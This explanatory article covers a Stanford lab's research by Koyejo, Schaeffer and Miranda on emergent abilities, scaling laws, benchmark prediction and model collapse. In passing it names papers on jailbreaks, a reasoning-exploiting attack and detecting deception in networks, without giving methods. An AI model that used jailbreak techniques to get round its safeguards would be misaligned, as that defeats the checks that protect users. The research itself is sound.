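# Sanmi Koyejo's research partnership with Rylan Schaeffer and his influence through students

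## Who are Koyejo, Schaeffer and Miranda, and how do they work together?

Sanmi (Oluwasanmi) Koyejo is an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford University and leads the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research lab (STAIR). Rylan Schaeffer and Brando Miranda joined the lab as PhD students. Since 2023, the three have worked with a changing group of other students and outside researchers on papers that test widely repeated claims about AI by examining how people measured the results. The best known, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, examines whether language models really gain abilities suddenly as they grow. It won an outstanding paper award at the 2023 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

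### Some terms

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of its training. Developers run the model over enormous amounts of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that really came next. They usually measure its error with cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

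Cross-entropy tends to fall smoothly as models get bigger, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. The simplest form is L(N) = a·N^(−α), where L is the cross-entropy, N is the number of parameters, and a and α are fitted constants. If α were 0.1, a model ten times larger would have about a fifth less cross-entropy. The formula gives a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a developer can fit it to small models and extend the line to a large one before paying to train it. Other scaling laws replace N with the amount of data or computing power.

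Most people care less about cross-entropy than about whether a model can add numbers or write working code. To test such abilities, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and a metric, which is the rule that turns the model's answers into a score. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the group's work depends on distinguishing them. A metric for arithmetic can give no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, or it can give partial credit. In an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda compared this to school, where a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks. The same answers to the same benchmark can therefore look like failure or near-success, depending on the metric.

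### Koyejo and his lab

Koyejo had planned on electrical engineering, and as a graduate student he worked on cognitive radio, communication networks that adapt to conditions by themselves. He used machine learning as a tool for that work until, as he put it in Astrobites' *Meet the AAS 248 Plenary Speakers* (2026), "I got excited about that part and dropped everything else."

Koyejo studied the choice of metric well before he turned to language models. In 2019 he published *Performance metric elicitation from pairwise classifier comparisons* with Gaurush Hiranandani, who later took his PhD in the group, Shant Boodaghians and Ruta Mehta. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as scans with and without a tumour, and every classifier trades one kind of mistake against another. A doctor may be unable to say how many false alarms one missed tumour is worth, but can often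 say which of two classifiers is preferable. Metric elicitation uses a series of such comparisons to work out the doctor's implicit weights and build a metric from them. Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *Research Topics* describes the aim as finding metrics that capture the preferences of the people with a stake in the result. A follow-up in 2020 applied the idea to fairness.

This assumes that people choose metrics and can choose badly. The later papers on language models apply the same premise to metrics that other researchers had chosen, often without much discussion.

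An undated roster from Stanford Trustworthy AI Research lists sixteen PhD students and six postdocs. Beyond those papers, the lab's members have published on fairness, privacy, medical imaging and AI policy. The lab calls its studies of scaling and benchmarks "AI measurement science". Arguing for this field in TIME's *Sanmi Koyejo* (2026), Koyejo said that a hospital, a school district or a regulator should be able to ask whether an evaluation means anything in its own setting "and get an answer with an error bar." He pointed out that clinical trials already rely on biomarkers whose predictive value researchers have established. AI benchmarks mostly lack such evidence, and he told Astrobites that people too readily treat a good benchmark score as evidence of a much broader ability.

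In his *Bio*, Koyejo says he sits on the board of the foundation that runs NeurIPS, is president of the organisation Black in AI, and was previously a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The lab acknowledges funding from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, so some of the companies whose models and claims it examines also help pay for it.

He also co-founded Virtue AI, an AI security company whose founders also include Bo Li and Dawn Song. Its products include automated red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and guardrails for models in use. In June 2026, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that Meta was hiring Koyejo, Li, Song and other members of the team, and that Koyejo would report to Rob Fergus, the head of Meta's fundamental research lab, FAIR. On 2 October, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta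 was letting go of the employees it had hired from the company, which a spokesperson attributed to clashing work styles. Koyejo was one of the June hires, so this probably includes him, but his departure is unconfirmed.

A company that sells protection against attacks on AI models stands to gain when research makes those attacks look dangerous. That is a reason to read the group's papers on jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give answers it was trained to refuse, with some caution. But this incentive doesn't explain all of the papers, since one of the main ones reports that a type of attack mostly failed to carry over from one model to another.

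### Miranda and Schaeffer before the partnership

Miranda has worked with Koyejo the longest. According to his CV, he took two degrees at MIT, did research there on the theory of deep learning with Tomaso Poggio, and became Koyejo's student at the University of Illinois in September 2018. He continued under him at Stanford from September 2022. At Illinois he worked on meta-learning, in which a model trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Some of his papers with Koyejo already have titles in the tone of the later work, such as *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021), about a popular meta-learning algorithm, and *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023). At Stanford he has developed his own line of research in mathematics and formal verification, where a computer checks a proof step by step.

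Schaeffer had done more elsewhere before he arrived. When he was about to start at Stanford, he had a master's degree from Harvard, had worked as a data scientist at Uber, and was doing research at MIT and an internship at DeepMind, according to Underline's *Rylan Schaeffer*. Schaeffer's *Publications* lists seven papers from before 2023. Koyejo is on none of them, while Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, is on five.

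One of the five is *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, a critique that Schaeffer wrote with Fiete and Mikail Khona for NeurIPS 2022. It concerns grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves about, forming a lattice over the floor. Other researchers had trained artificial neural networks to keep track of their position, found units that fired in a similar lattice, and taken this as a clue to why brains have grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued that training a network to track its position did not by itself produce the lattice, which depended heavily on particular choices the modellers had made in setting up the networks, and that the resemblance was therefore weak evidence about the brain. Schaeffer's summary is that deep learning models of the brain "don't automatically provide scientific insight without careful analysis."

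Schaeffer's scepticism therefore predates the partnership, as does his typical critique, which traces a striking result back to a decision by the researchers. That decision concerned how to build a model in the grid-cell case and how to score one in the emergent abilities paper. He continued the grid-cell dispute at Stanford, writing two more critical papers with Koyejo, Khona and Fiete in late 2023. The same four, with two colleagues, also published their own model in which grid cells do arise from learning, so the critiques don't seem hostile to the whole approach.

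As of December 2026, there is no firm evidence that either student has finished his doctorate or taken a new post. The lab's roster lists both men as current PhD students. Miranda's CV, which gives citation counts as of 14 May 2026, lists his PhD as "2022-2026 (expected)" and no job after it. The evidence for Schaeffer is an older, undated profile from Stanford Trustworthy AI Research that describes him as a fourth-year student. It probably dates from the 2024–25 academic year, because Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, called him a second-year student in 2023, when the emergent abilities paper was new.

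### Who does what

There are few first-hand accounts of the collaboration, and the AIhub interview is the most useful. In it, Miranda said that Schaeffer was in the lab on a rotation, a trial period with a research group for new PhD students, and "should get credit for the idea and testing" in the emergent abilities paper. The two students were taking a class in which the professors talked about emergent abilities. Schaeffer led the questioning, and neither student found the answers satisfying. They then went through several hypotheses and pursued the one whose evidence kept getting stronger. The idea seems to have come from the students. Miranda said that their personalities and Koyejo's suited this kind of research, but he did not describe what Koyejo contributed.

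In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. Schaeffer's publication list has 32 entries that name both him and Koyejo, counting a few papers twice because their workshop versions are listed separately. Koyejo is last on 24 of them and Schaeffer is first on 17. When someone else is last, it tends to be a senior figure from another group, such as Fiete on the grid-cell papers or the AI safety researcher Mrinank Sharma on two papers about jailbreaks. Author order is a convention, however, and doesn't show whether a professor shaped every experiment or mainly gave good students room and advice.

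Miranda is usually a middle author on the papers Schaeffer leads. He is first author on his own projects, such as the mathematics benchmark Putnam-AXIOM, with Koyejo again as last author.

Three other names recur:

- Joshua Kazdan, a PhD student in the lab, is on ten entries in Schaeffer's list, all from October 2024 or later. He is first author on four of them, including one on synthetic data (training data that a model has produced) and one on predicting how a model's success rate rises with repeated attempts.
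- Ken Liu, also a PhD student there, is on four. Three concern test set contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data.
- Elyas Obbad, whom the roster does not include, is on three, and led a paper on selecting training data by how well it compresses.

In some papers Schaeffer looks more like a junior supervisor. Two 2023 workshop papers on detecting tampering and deception in neural networks list the undergraduates Dhruv Pai and Andres Carranza as the first two authors, Schaeffer third and Koyejo last. That would fit Koyejo's general remarks about mentoring, though he did not connect them to these students. He told Astrobites that "pure production is no longer enough" now that technology makes output easy, and that good mentors help students develop judgement and taste.

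Schaeffer has also done much research without Koyejo. In 2023 he alone wrote *Pretraining on the test set is all you need*, a satire in which a model gets perfect benchmark scores because it has trained on the benchmarks. In 2025 he, Kazdan and Yegor Denisov-Blanch published a critical re-analysis of min-p sampling, a method for choosing the next token when a model writes text. He was one of many authors of *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), and he worked with other groups on a defence against jailbreaks and on an attack that exploits a model's written reasoning. The satire and the min-p paper are as sceptical as anything he has written with Koyejo. Together with the grid-cell critique, they suggest that Schaeffer brought much of this sceptical style to the lab, though Koyejo's work on metrics and Miranda's on meta-learning had already led in that direction.

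### Schaeffer's case for refutation

Schaeffer has defended the approach in general terms. In a podcast interview, Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), he used an example from physics. Late nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley worked out how the Earth's motion through the aether should affect light, looked for the effect, and did not find it. Schaeffer said this failure made room for Einstein's relativity. He quoted Einstein as saying that nobody would have accepted the theory as even a partial rescue if the experiment had not first caused "serious embarrassment." He concluded that physics advanced because people pointed out that the existing ideas were inadequate or wrong.

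Eighteen years passed between the 1887 experiment and special relativity in 1905, and in the meantime physicists such as Hendrik Lorentz adjusted the aether theory to fit the result. The example supports the view that a refutation can clear the way for a better theory, but it gives less support to the idea that refutation is enough, since somebody still had to come up with relativity.

Schaeffer turned this view into a proposal in 2025, when he, Kazdan, Miranda and others argued that machine learning conferences should set up a dedicated track for refutations and critiques. NeurIPS accepted the paper for an oral presentation. Schaeffer has also been willing to question his own best-known claim. More than a year after his paper on emergent abilities appeared, he told Imbue that "the jury is definitely still out" and that models might have such abilities after all.

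## Do language models gain abilities suddenly, or does the measurement make it look so?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo set out to test a claim from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 survey by Wei, Tay and colleagues, written mostly at Google. Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs well above chance. Extending the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the climb.

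OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA did so until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more clearly did. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM, a model of broadly the same type, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

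If abilities arrive like this, today's failures are a poor guide to what the next model will do, and a larger model could acquire a dangerous skill without warning. Wei and colleagues noted that exact match, a metric that gives credit only for a perfect answer, could hide gradual progress. But they thought this was "at best an incomplete explanation", because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a category.

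### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the metric the main explanation. Their derivation starts from the scaling law for cross-entropy. As the cross-entropy L falls with size, the probability of getting a token right, *p* = e^(−L), rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that a task needs *n* correct tokens in a row. If each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of an exact match is about *p*^*n*. The expected number of wrong tokens is *n*(1 − *p*). For an answer of five tokens:

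| Chance that each token is right | Chance of an exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

The model makes one fewer error at each step, but exact match rises by 14 percentage points and then by 42. Longer answers exaggerate the effect. With twenty tokens, exact match would be below 0.1% at *p* = 0.7 and about 12% at *p* = 0.9.

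The authors acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. For example, a model that fails to carry a one will probably get the next digit wrong too. They use the formula as an approximation and check whether real models roughly follow it.

Exact match still rises smoothly in this model, so the formula alone doesn't explain why small models seem to lack an ability altogether. The authors attribute that to the size of the test. At *p* = 0.2, a five-token answer is right about once in 3,000 attempts. On a test with 100 questions, the model would score exactly zero about 97% of the time, and a reader would conclude that it cannot do the task. A test with more questions would show a low but nonzero success rate.

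Gaps between model sizes can also make improvement look sudden. The authors had access to only four GPT-3 models, and the largest, at 175 billion parameters, was 26 times the size of the next. Any improvement between those two sizes appears on a graph as a single step.

### The paper's three tests

Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Koyejo first had the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs with token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the curves became much smoother. When they generated more test questions, every model in the family scored above chance even when the whole answer had to be right. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as *p*^*n* predicts, where *p* is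 the probability of getting each token right and *n* is the number of tokens.

Outsiders could not query the other model families with reported jumps, so the second test used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by hundreds of researchers. If models really changed abruptly, the jumps should show up under any reasonable metric. A formula comparing a model family's total gain with its typical step from one size to the next showed possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, jumps appeared under only 4 of the 39, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the option the model gives the highest probability is correct and 0 otherwise.

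How strongly the 92% figure counts as evidence depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, because metrics used more often will show more jumps, whatever their cause. The follow-up on LaMDA is better evidence because it keeps the model and task fixed. When tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade were rescored with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

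For the third test, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability to rebuild images suddenly. They got the same effect with image classifiers by giving credit only when several images in a row were classified correctly. These results prove that the choice of metric can produce a jump, but they don't show how many of the jumps in language models came about that way.

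### The case for real jumps

Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want an exactly correct answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted much of the paper's argument in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), but thought abilities could still be hard to predict in practice. An athlete's jump gets steadily higher with training, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Long reasoning requires many steps to go right, and one mistake can ruin the rest. Researchers often can't break a hard task into its steps before someone has solved it, so they may not be able to predict which tasks the next model will manage, even with a perfect forecast of cross-entropy.

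Tianshi Li of Northeastern University drew a similar conclusion in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. Since the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when, Li said, "these abilities are still unpredictable."

These objections leave the paper's account of the jumps intact. Jumps that remain under a smooth metric challenge it more directly. Wei's example is transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, where cross-entropy itself has a large kink, even though the paper's derivation assumes it is smooth. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) lists several more cases, including translation from French to English. The translation case is weaker because it relies on BLEU, which scores a translation by the short runs of words it shares with a reference translation. Schaeffer,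 Miranda and Koyejo had shown in simulations that BLEU is itself a sharp metric.

Berti and colleagues also describe two later experiments. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and still found jumps on MMLU and a Chinese exam when they used the Brier score. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models learned the biographical facts. They found abrupt transitions as they increased either the model's size or the share of biographies, and the transitions also appeared in the cross-entropy on unseen text.

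Berti and colleagues argue that scoring the arithmetic test by edit distance may reward answers that look right more than ability to add. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is one edit away but wrong by 7,000. They also object that the graphs with extra test data use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks gentle. Both points are fair, but the data include no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so they can't show how abrupt that rise was.

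Their criticism of the BIG-Bench survey is less convincing. They consider its cutoff of 100 on the emergence formula too strict and suggest that scores of 20 or more might count. But their own example of an obvious jump, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, gets only 8.5 on the formula and would fail the looser cutoff too. The formula seems badly suited to short series of models, whatever the cutoff.

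A third possibility is that chance in training creates many of the jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same models repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting state. On some tasks the runs split into two groups, one that learned the task and one that didn't. The probability of learning the task rose gradually with model size, but a graph with one run per size could show a smooth curve or a jump, depending on luck. The split remained under continuous metrics, so on this account the jumps reflect real differences between runs.

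Much larger samples also support the gradual view. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang compared 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. But averaging over so many differently trained models could hide a jump within one model family.

The evidence suggests that metrics and small tests explain many of the early examples, including some of the most famous, but not every jump. The paper claims no more than that. According to its limitations section, nothing in the paper means language models "cannot display emergent abilities", and only some earlier claims appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further when publicizing the work. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), he said that "the mirage disappears" when one changes the metric, and that if artificial general intelligence emerges,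 "we should be able to see it coming." The three tests don't support that forecast. He later told Imbue that the question was still open and described the main lesson more modestly, saying that anyone who wants to predict a model's abilities has to consider how the model improves, which metric scores it and how much test data there is.

### Why benchmark scores are hard to predict

Wei had said that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could be used to forecast the abrupt one, but had seen no substantial evidence that this worked. The group took up the problem in a paper that later appeared at ICML 2025. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, evaluated five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score tracked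 the computing power spent on its training, then followed that relationship through each step of the scoring. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, it went as follows:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could have written. For about 90% of questions, the correlation with computing power is above 0.75.
2. Turn the logarithm back into a probability. This keeps the models in the same order, so their rank correlation with computing power stays the same.
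3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, so that the options sum to 1. Only about 40% of questions now have a correlation above 0.75.
4. Give 1 if the right answer has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The correlation drops again.

The damage begins at the third step, when the probabilities of the wrong answers enter the calculation. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It is correct if it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong answer 0.2, but incorrect if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong answer. A better model can even get a question wrong that a weaker one gets right. If a small model gives the right answer 0.04 and each wrong one 0.01, it is correct. A larger model that gives the right answer 0.08 but one wrong answer 0.10 is incorrect, even though it gives the right answer twice the probability.

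Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such accidents don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because accuracy depends on which option has the highest probability on each question, and the average probability of wrong answers is little help in predicting that. They found that probabilities on right and wrong answers tend to rise together as models grow, perhaps because larger models learn what a plausible answer looks like. For any given probability on the right answer, though, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. They suggested forecasting each wrong answer separately but left open whether anyone could do it accurately.

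The emergent abilities paper had recommended continuous metrics as probably better for forecasting, but this result shows that a smooth metric can still be hard to predict. The Brier score is continuous and had removed LaMDA's jumps, but here it did almost nothing to restore the link between scores and computing power.

Other groups disagree about how predictable benchmark performance is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-analysed existing data and found that benchmark performance, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in the training budget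 on several popular benchmarks, if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. The two findings are compatible if prediction works well under controlled conditions but fails when researchers pool models trained in different ways.

In the group's latest attempt, *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), including Schaeffer and Koyejo, borrow a method from educational testing. They give each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty *z*. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − z))), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. They found that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. Once they had estimated the difficulties from existing models, they needed only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate a new model's ability, with results at least as good as the usual method's. The study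 covered 6,612 checkpoints (snapshots of models saved during training) and 37,682 questions. The method greatly reduces the testing needed for forecasts, but it does not model the individual wrong answers.

### Scaling laws for answers that a model writes

Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what people use language models for, such as solving a problem from scratch. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues looked for scaling laws that cover written answers. They tested Pythia, a family of eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters, on 128 school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The score was pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

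They fitted three formulas for −log(pass@k), each with its own constants for every value of *k*:

- **Computing power:** E + A/C^α, where C is the computing power used in pretraining.
- **Parameters and tokens:** E + A/N^β + B/D^γ, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- **Reference solutions:** E + K·(−log G)^κ, where G is the average probability that the model gives to the benchmark's own worked solutions.

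To test how well the formulas forecast, the researchers set aside the model trained with the most computing power, fitted each formula to models trained with less, and compared its prediction with the real result. All three formulas predicted about equally well. With the first, forecasts on GSM8K became reliable once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's computing power. The error in −log(pass@k) then levelled off at around 10% for both one attempt and 100. Forecasts for 10,000 attempts required models closer to the target in computing power. The second formula fitted the existing models better than the first but was not much better at predicting the largest.

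The third formula stood out for its stability on GSM8K, where its constants barely changed even when the researchers fitted it only to models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. On MATH, the constants settled only when the models were within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. This made it less stable there than the first formula, and the researchers do not know why. The third formula's input is the probability that the large model itself assigns to the reference solutions, so a developer who has not yet trained that model would have to forecast this probability first.

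The constant E is supposed to be the error that remains however much computing power is used. For a single attempt at GSM8K, it was about 2, which would cap the success rate at e^(−2), or roughly 14%. Berti and colleagues cite a score of 96.4% on the same benchmark for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much later model. The "irreducible" error is therefore specific to Pythia and how its developers trained it. The authors name their reliance on one model family as the main limitation. They chose Pythia because they knew of no other public family with enough checkpoints, a wide enough range of sizes and known amounts of training data.

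### Did the Chinchilla result hold?

The second formula copies one from the most influential study of how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat larger ones. Later researchers raised concerns about the wide uncertainty in the study's estimates and found inconsistencies between its methods.

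Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found another discrepancy in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They used a standard formula to recalculate the sizes of the 50 models in the Chinchilla study's table from the published architectures. None matched the reported size. The average gap was 7.4% and the largest was 15.2%. Changing one multiplier in the formula from 4 to 5 reproduced 44 of the reported sizes. That left three possible sets of model sizes, the reported one and one from each version of the formula.

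Refitting the scaling law with each set gave a ratio of about 20 every time, so the original finding held. With the standard formula, the ratio stayed slightly more constant as budgets grew, which would strengthen the 2022 result, but the uncertainty is too large to be sure.

They then deliberately distorted the model sizes to test how well the result held up. Multiplying every size by the same number changed the recommended ratio but kept it constant across budgets, and random noise mostly added uncertainty. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model made the best ratio rise or fall with the budget, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones. Stretching or compressing the range of sizes had a similar effect. Such errors can easily happen in practice, for instance when researchers disagree about whether to count the parameters that represent the vocabulary.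 The check reuses the original training runs and varies only the model sizes, so it can't establish whether 20 tokens per parameter is also right for other data or newer architectures.

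## What did the group find when it tested claims about model collapse and jailbreaks?

The scaling laws in the previous section relate performance to the amount of training data but don't account for where the data come from. More and more of the text on the web comes from language models. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned that training on this synthetic data would damage later models. They called the damage "model collapse" and described two stages. A model first loses rare kinds of example, then blends distinct kinds together until its output looks little like the original data. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2024, and the Wall Street Journal compared the process to inbreeding.

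### Does new data replace the old?

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most of these studies discarded the old data at every step. The first model trained on real data, and each later model trained only on the output of the one before it. On the web, new text is added to the old, so the researchers compared replacing the data with accumulating it, where each model trains on the original data plus everything generated since.

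Their mathematical argument uses linear regression, in a set-up borrowed from Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. There are T examples, each with d input numbers and a label that is a weighted sum of them plus random noise of variance σ². Each generation estimates the weights and uses them to produce T new labels, again with noise. Under replacement, every generation's noise carries over in full, so the error after n generations is:

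σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

Under accumulation, the labels added at generation i make up only 1/i of the data at that point. Their noise shifts the estimate by 1/i as much, which adds 1/i² to the squared error:

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations there are. Dohmatob and two colleagues suggested an intermediate case for comparison, in which each generation discards the old data but produces a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one would have been. The error then grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which has no upper limit, so extra data alone slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

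| Error relative to the first generation | After 10 generations | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10 | 100 |
| Replacement with ever larger synthetic sets | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Accumulation | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The theorem requires at least d + 2 examples per generation and inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable. Every generation reuses the same inputs, so only the labels are synthetic, whereas a language model generates whole texts. The result explains how old data can limit the damage, but it doesn't prove that this happens in language models.

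The researchers trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, rose over the generations on unseen stories when each model's output replaced the earlier training data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to that data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data were synthetic. A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules gave a similar result over eight generations.

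For models that generate faces, accumulation only slowed the decline. The error kept rising, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures. The group counts this as avoiding collapse, but they define avoidance as bounded error, and the face experiment doesn't establish that the error is bounded. They also mention an earlier study in which a different image model, trained on much less data, deteriorated quickly even with accumulation.

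In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used. Two were simple statistical models, and the third was fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further for a particular use. The models collapsed in all three settings under replacement but in none under accumulation, although one of the statistical models could still get worse very slowly under accumulation unless the researchers tuned it carefully.

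### How much harm remains?

Keeping the real data doesn't make synthetic data harmless. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a single round of training on a mixture. If m is the total number of examples, p the synthetic share and c² the mismatch between synthetic and real data, the error in their simplest case is approximately:

σ²d/m + p²c²

More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so performance eventually stops improving. They concluded that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause this plateau. That is true in the model, but the remaining error may be tiny. With σ² and c² both equal to 1, a 1% share of synthetic data leaves an error of 0.0001, which matters only once there are about 10,000 examples per input dimension. A 10% share leaves an error of 0.01, which matters after about 100 examples per dimension.

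This result is compatible with the group's theorem because Gerstgrasser and colleagues fixed the amount of data per generation and increased the number of generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues fixed the quality of the synthetic data and increased the amount. The accumulation formula also contains a version of the same problem. After ten generations, a model has ten times as much data as the first model but 55% more error, whereas ten times as much real data would have cut the error to less than a tenth.

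Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on a mixture of original and synthetic children's stories. The synthetic data slowed improvement. They expected an eventual plateau but did not observe one in this experiment.

Theorists differ on how much real data is needed to prevent model collapse. Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, showed that a constant share of real data ensures convergence in the setting they analysed. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, found that errors grow exponentially over the generations without sufficient real data. The accumulation theorem allows the real share to fall towards zero as synthetic data accumulate, but it covers only linear regression.

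Accumulation also takes more computing power with each new model, because the training set keeps growing. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tried training each model on a sample of constant size drawn from all the available data. The error rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. This setup is probably closer to what a developer with limited computing power would face, but as of early 2025 no one had proved that the error must level off.

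Their last experiment found that the value of synthetic data depends on how much real data a developer has. When they fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model on 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,000 synthetic ones reduced the error. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always increased the error, and removing the synthetic data sometimes helped more than doubling the real data. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) reports a related result for fine-tuning on mathematics and physics problems. For a fixed number of training examples, new real questions generally helped more than additional answers to old questions, which helped more than invented questions.

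### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the disagreement is about words. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions, which fall into three loose families:

- **Error on real data:** it rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit.
- **The range of outputs:** variety shrinks to nothing, distinct kinds of data vanish or merge, rare cases vanish, or the model produces things that the real data would never contain.
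- **The value of more data:** the scaling law changes.

In one experiment, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the experiment's graph as evidence against collapse because the error had not grown without limit.

Schaeffer and colleagues found similar shifts within Shumailov's 2023 paper. Shumailov and colleagues proved that repeatedly fitting a bell curve to samples from the previous curve makes the expected distance from the original grow without limit. This unlimited growth comes from the curve's centre drifting away from where it started. The curve also narrows, which fits the idea of losing rare cases, but narrowing can add only a limited amount to the distance. When Shumailov's team fine-tuned a language model on its own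 output, the error settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They still called this collapse because later models wrote text that the first would never have produced.

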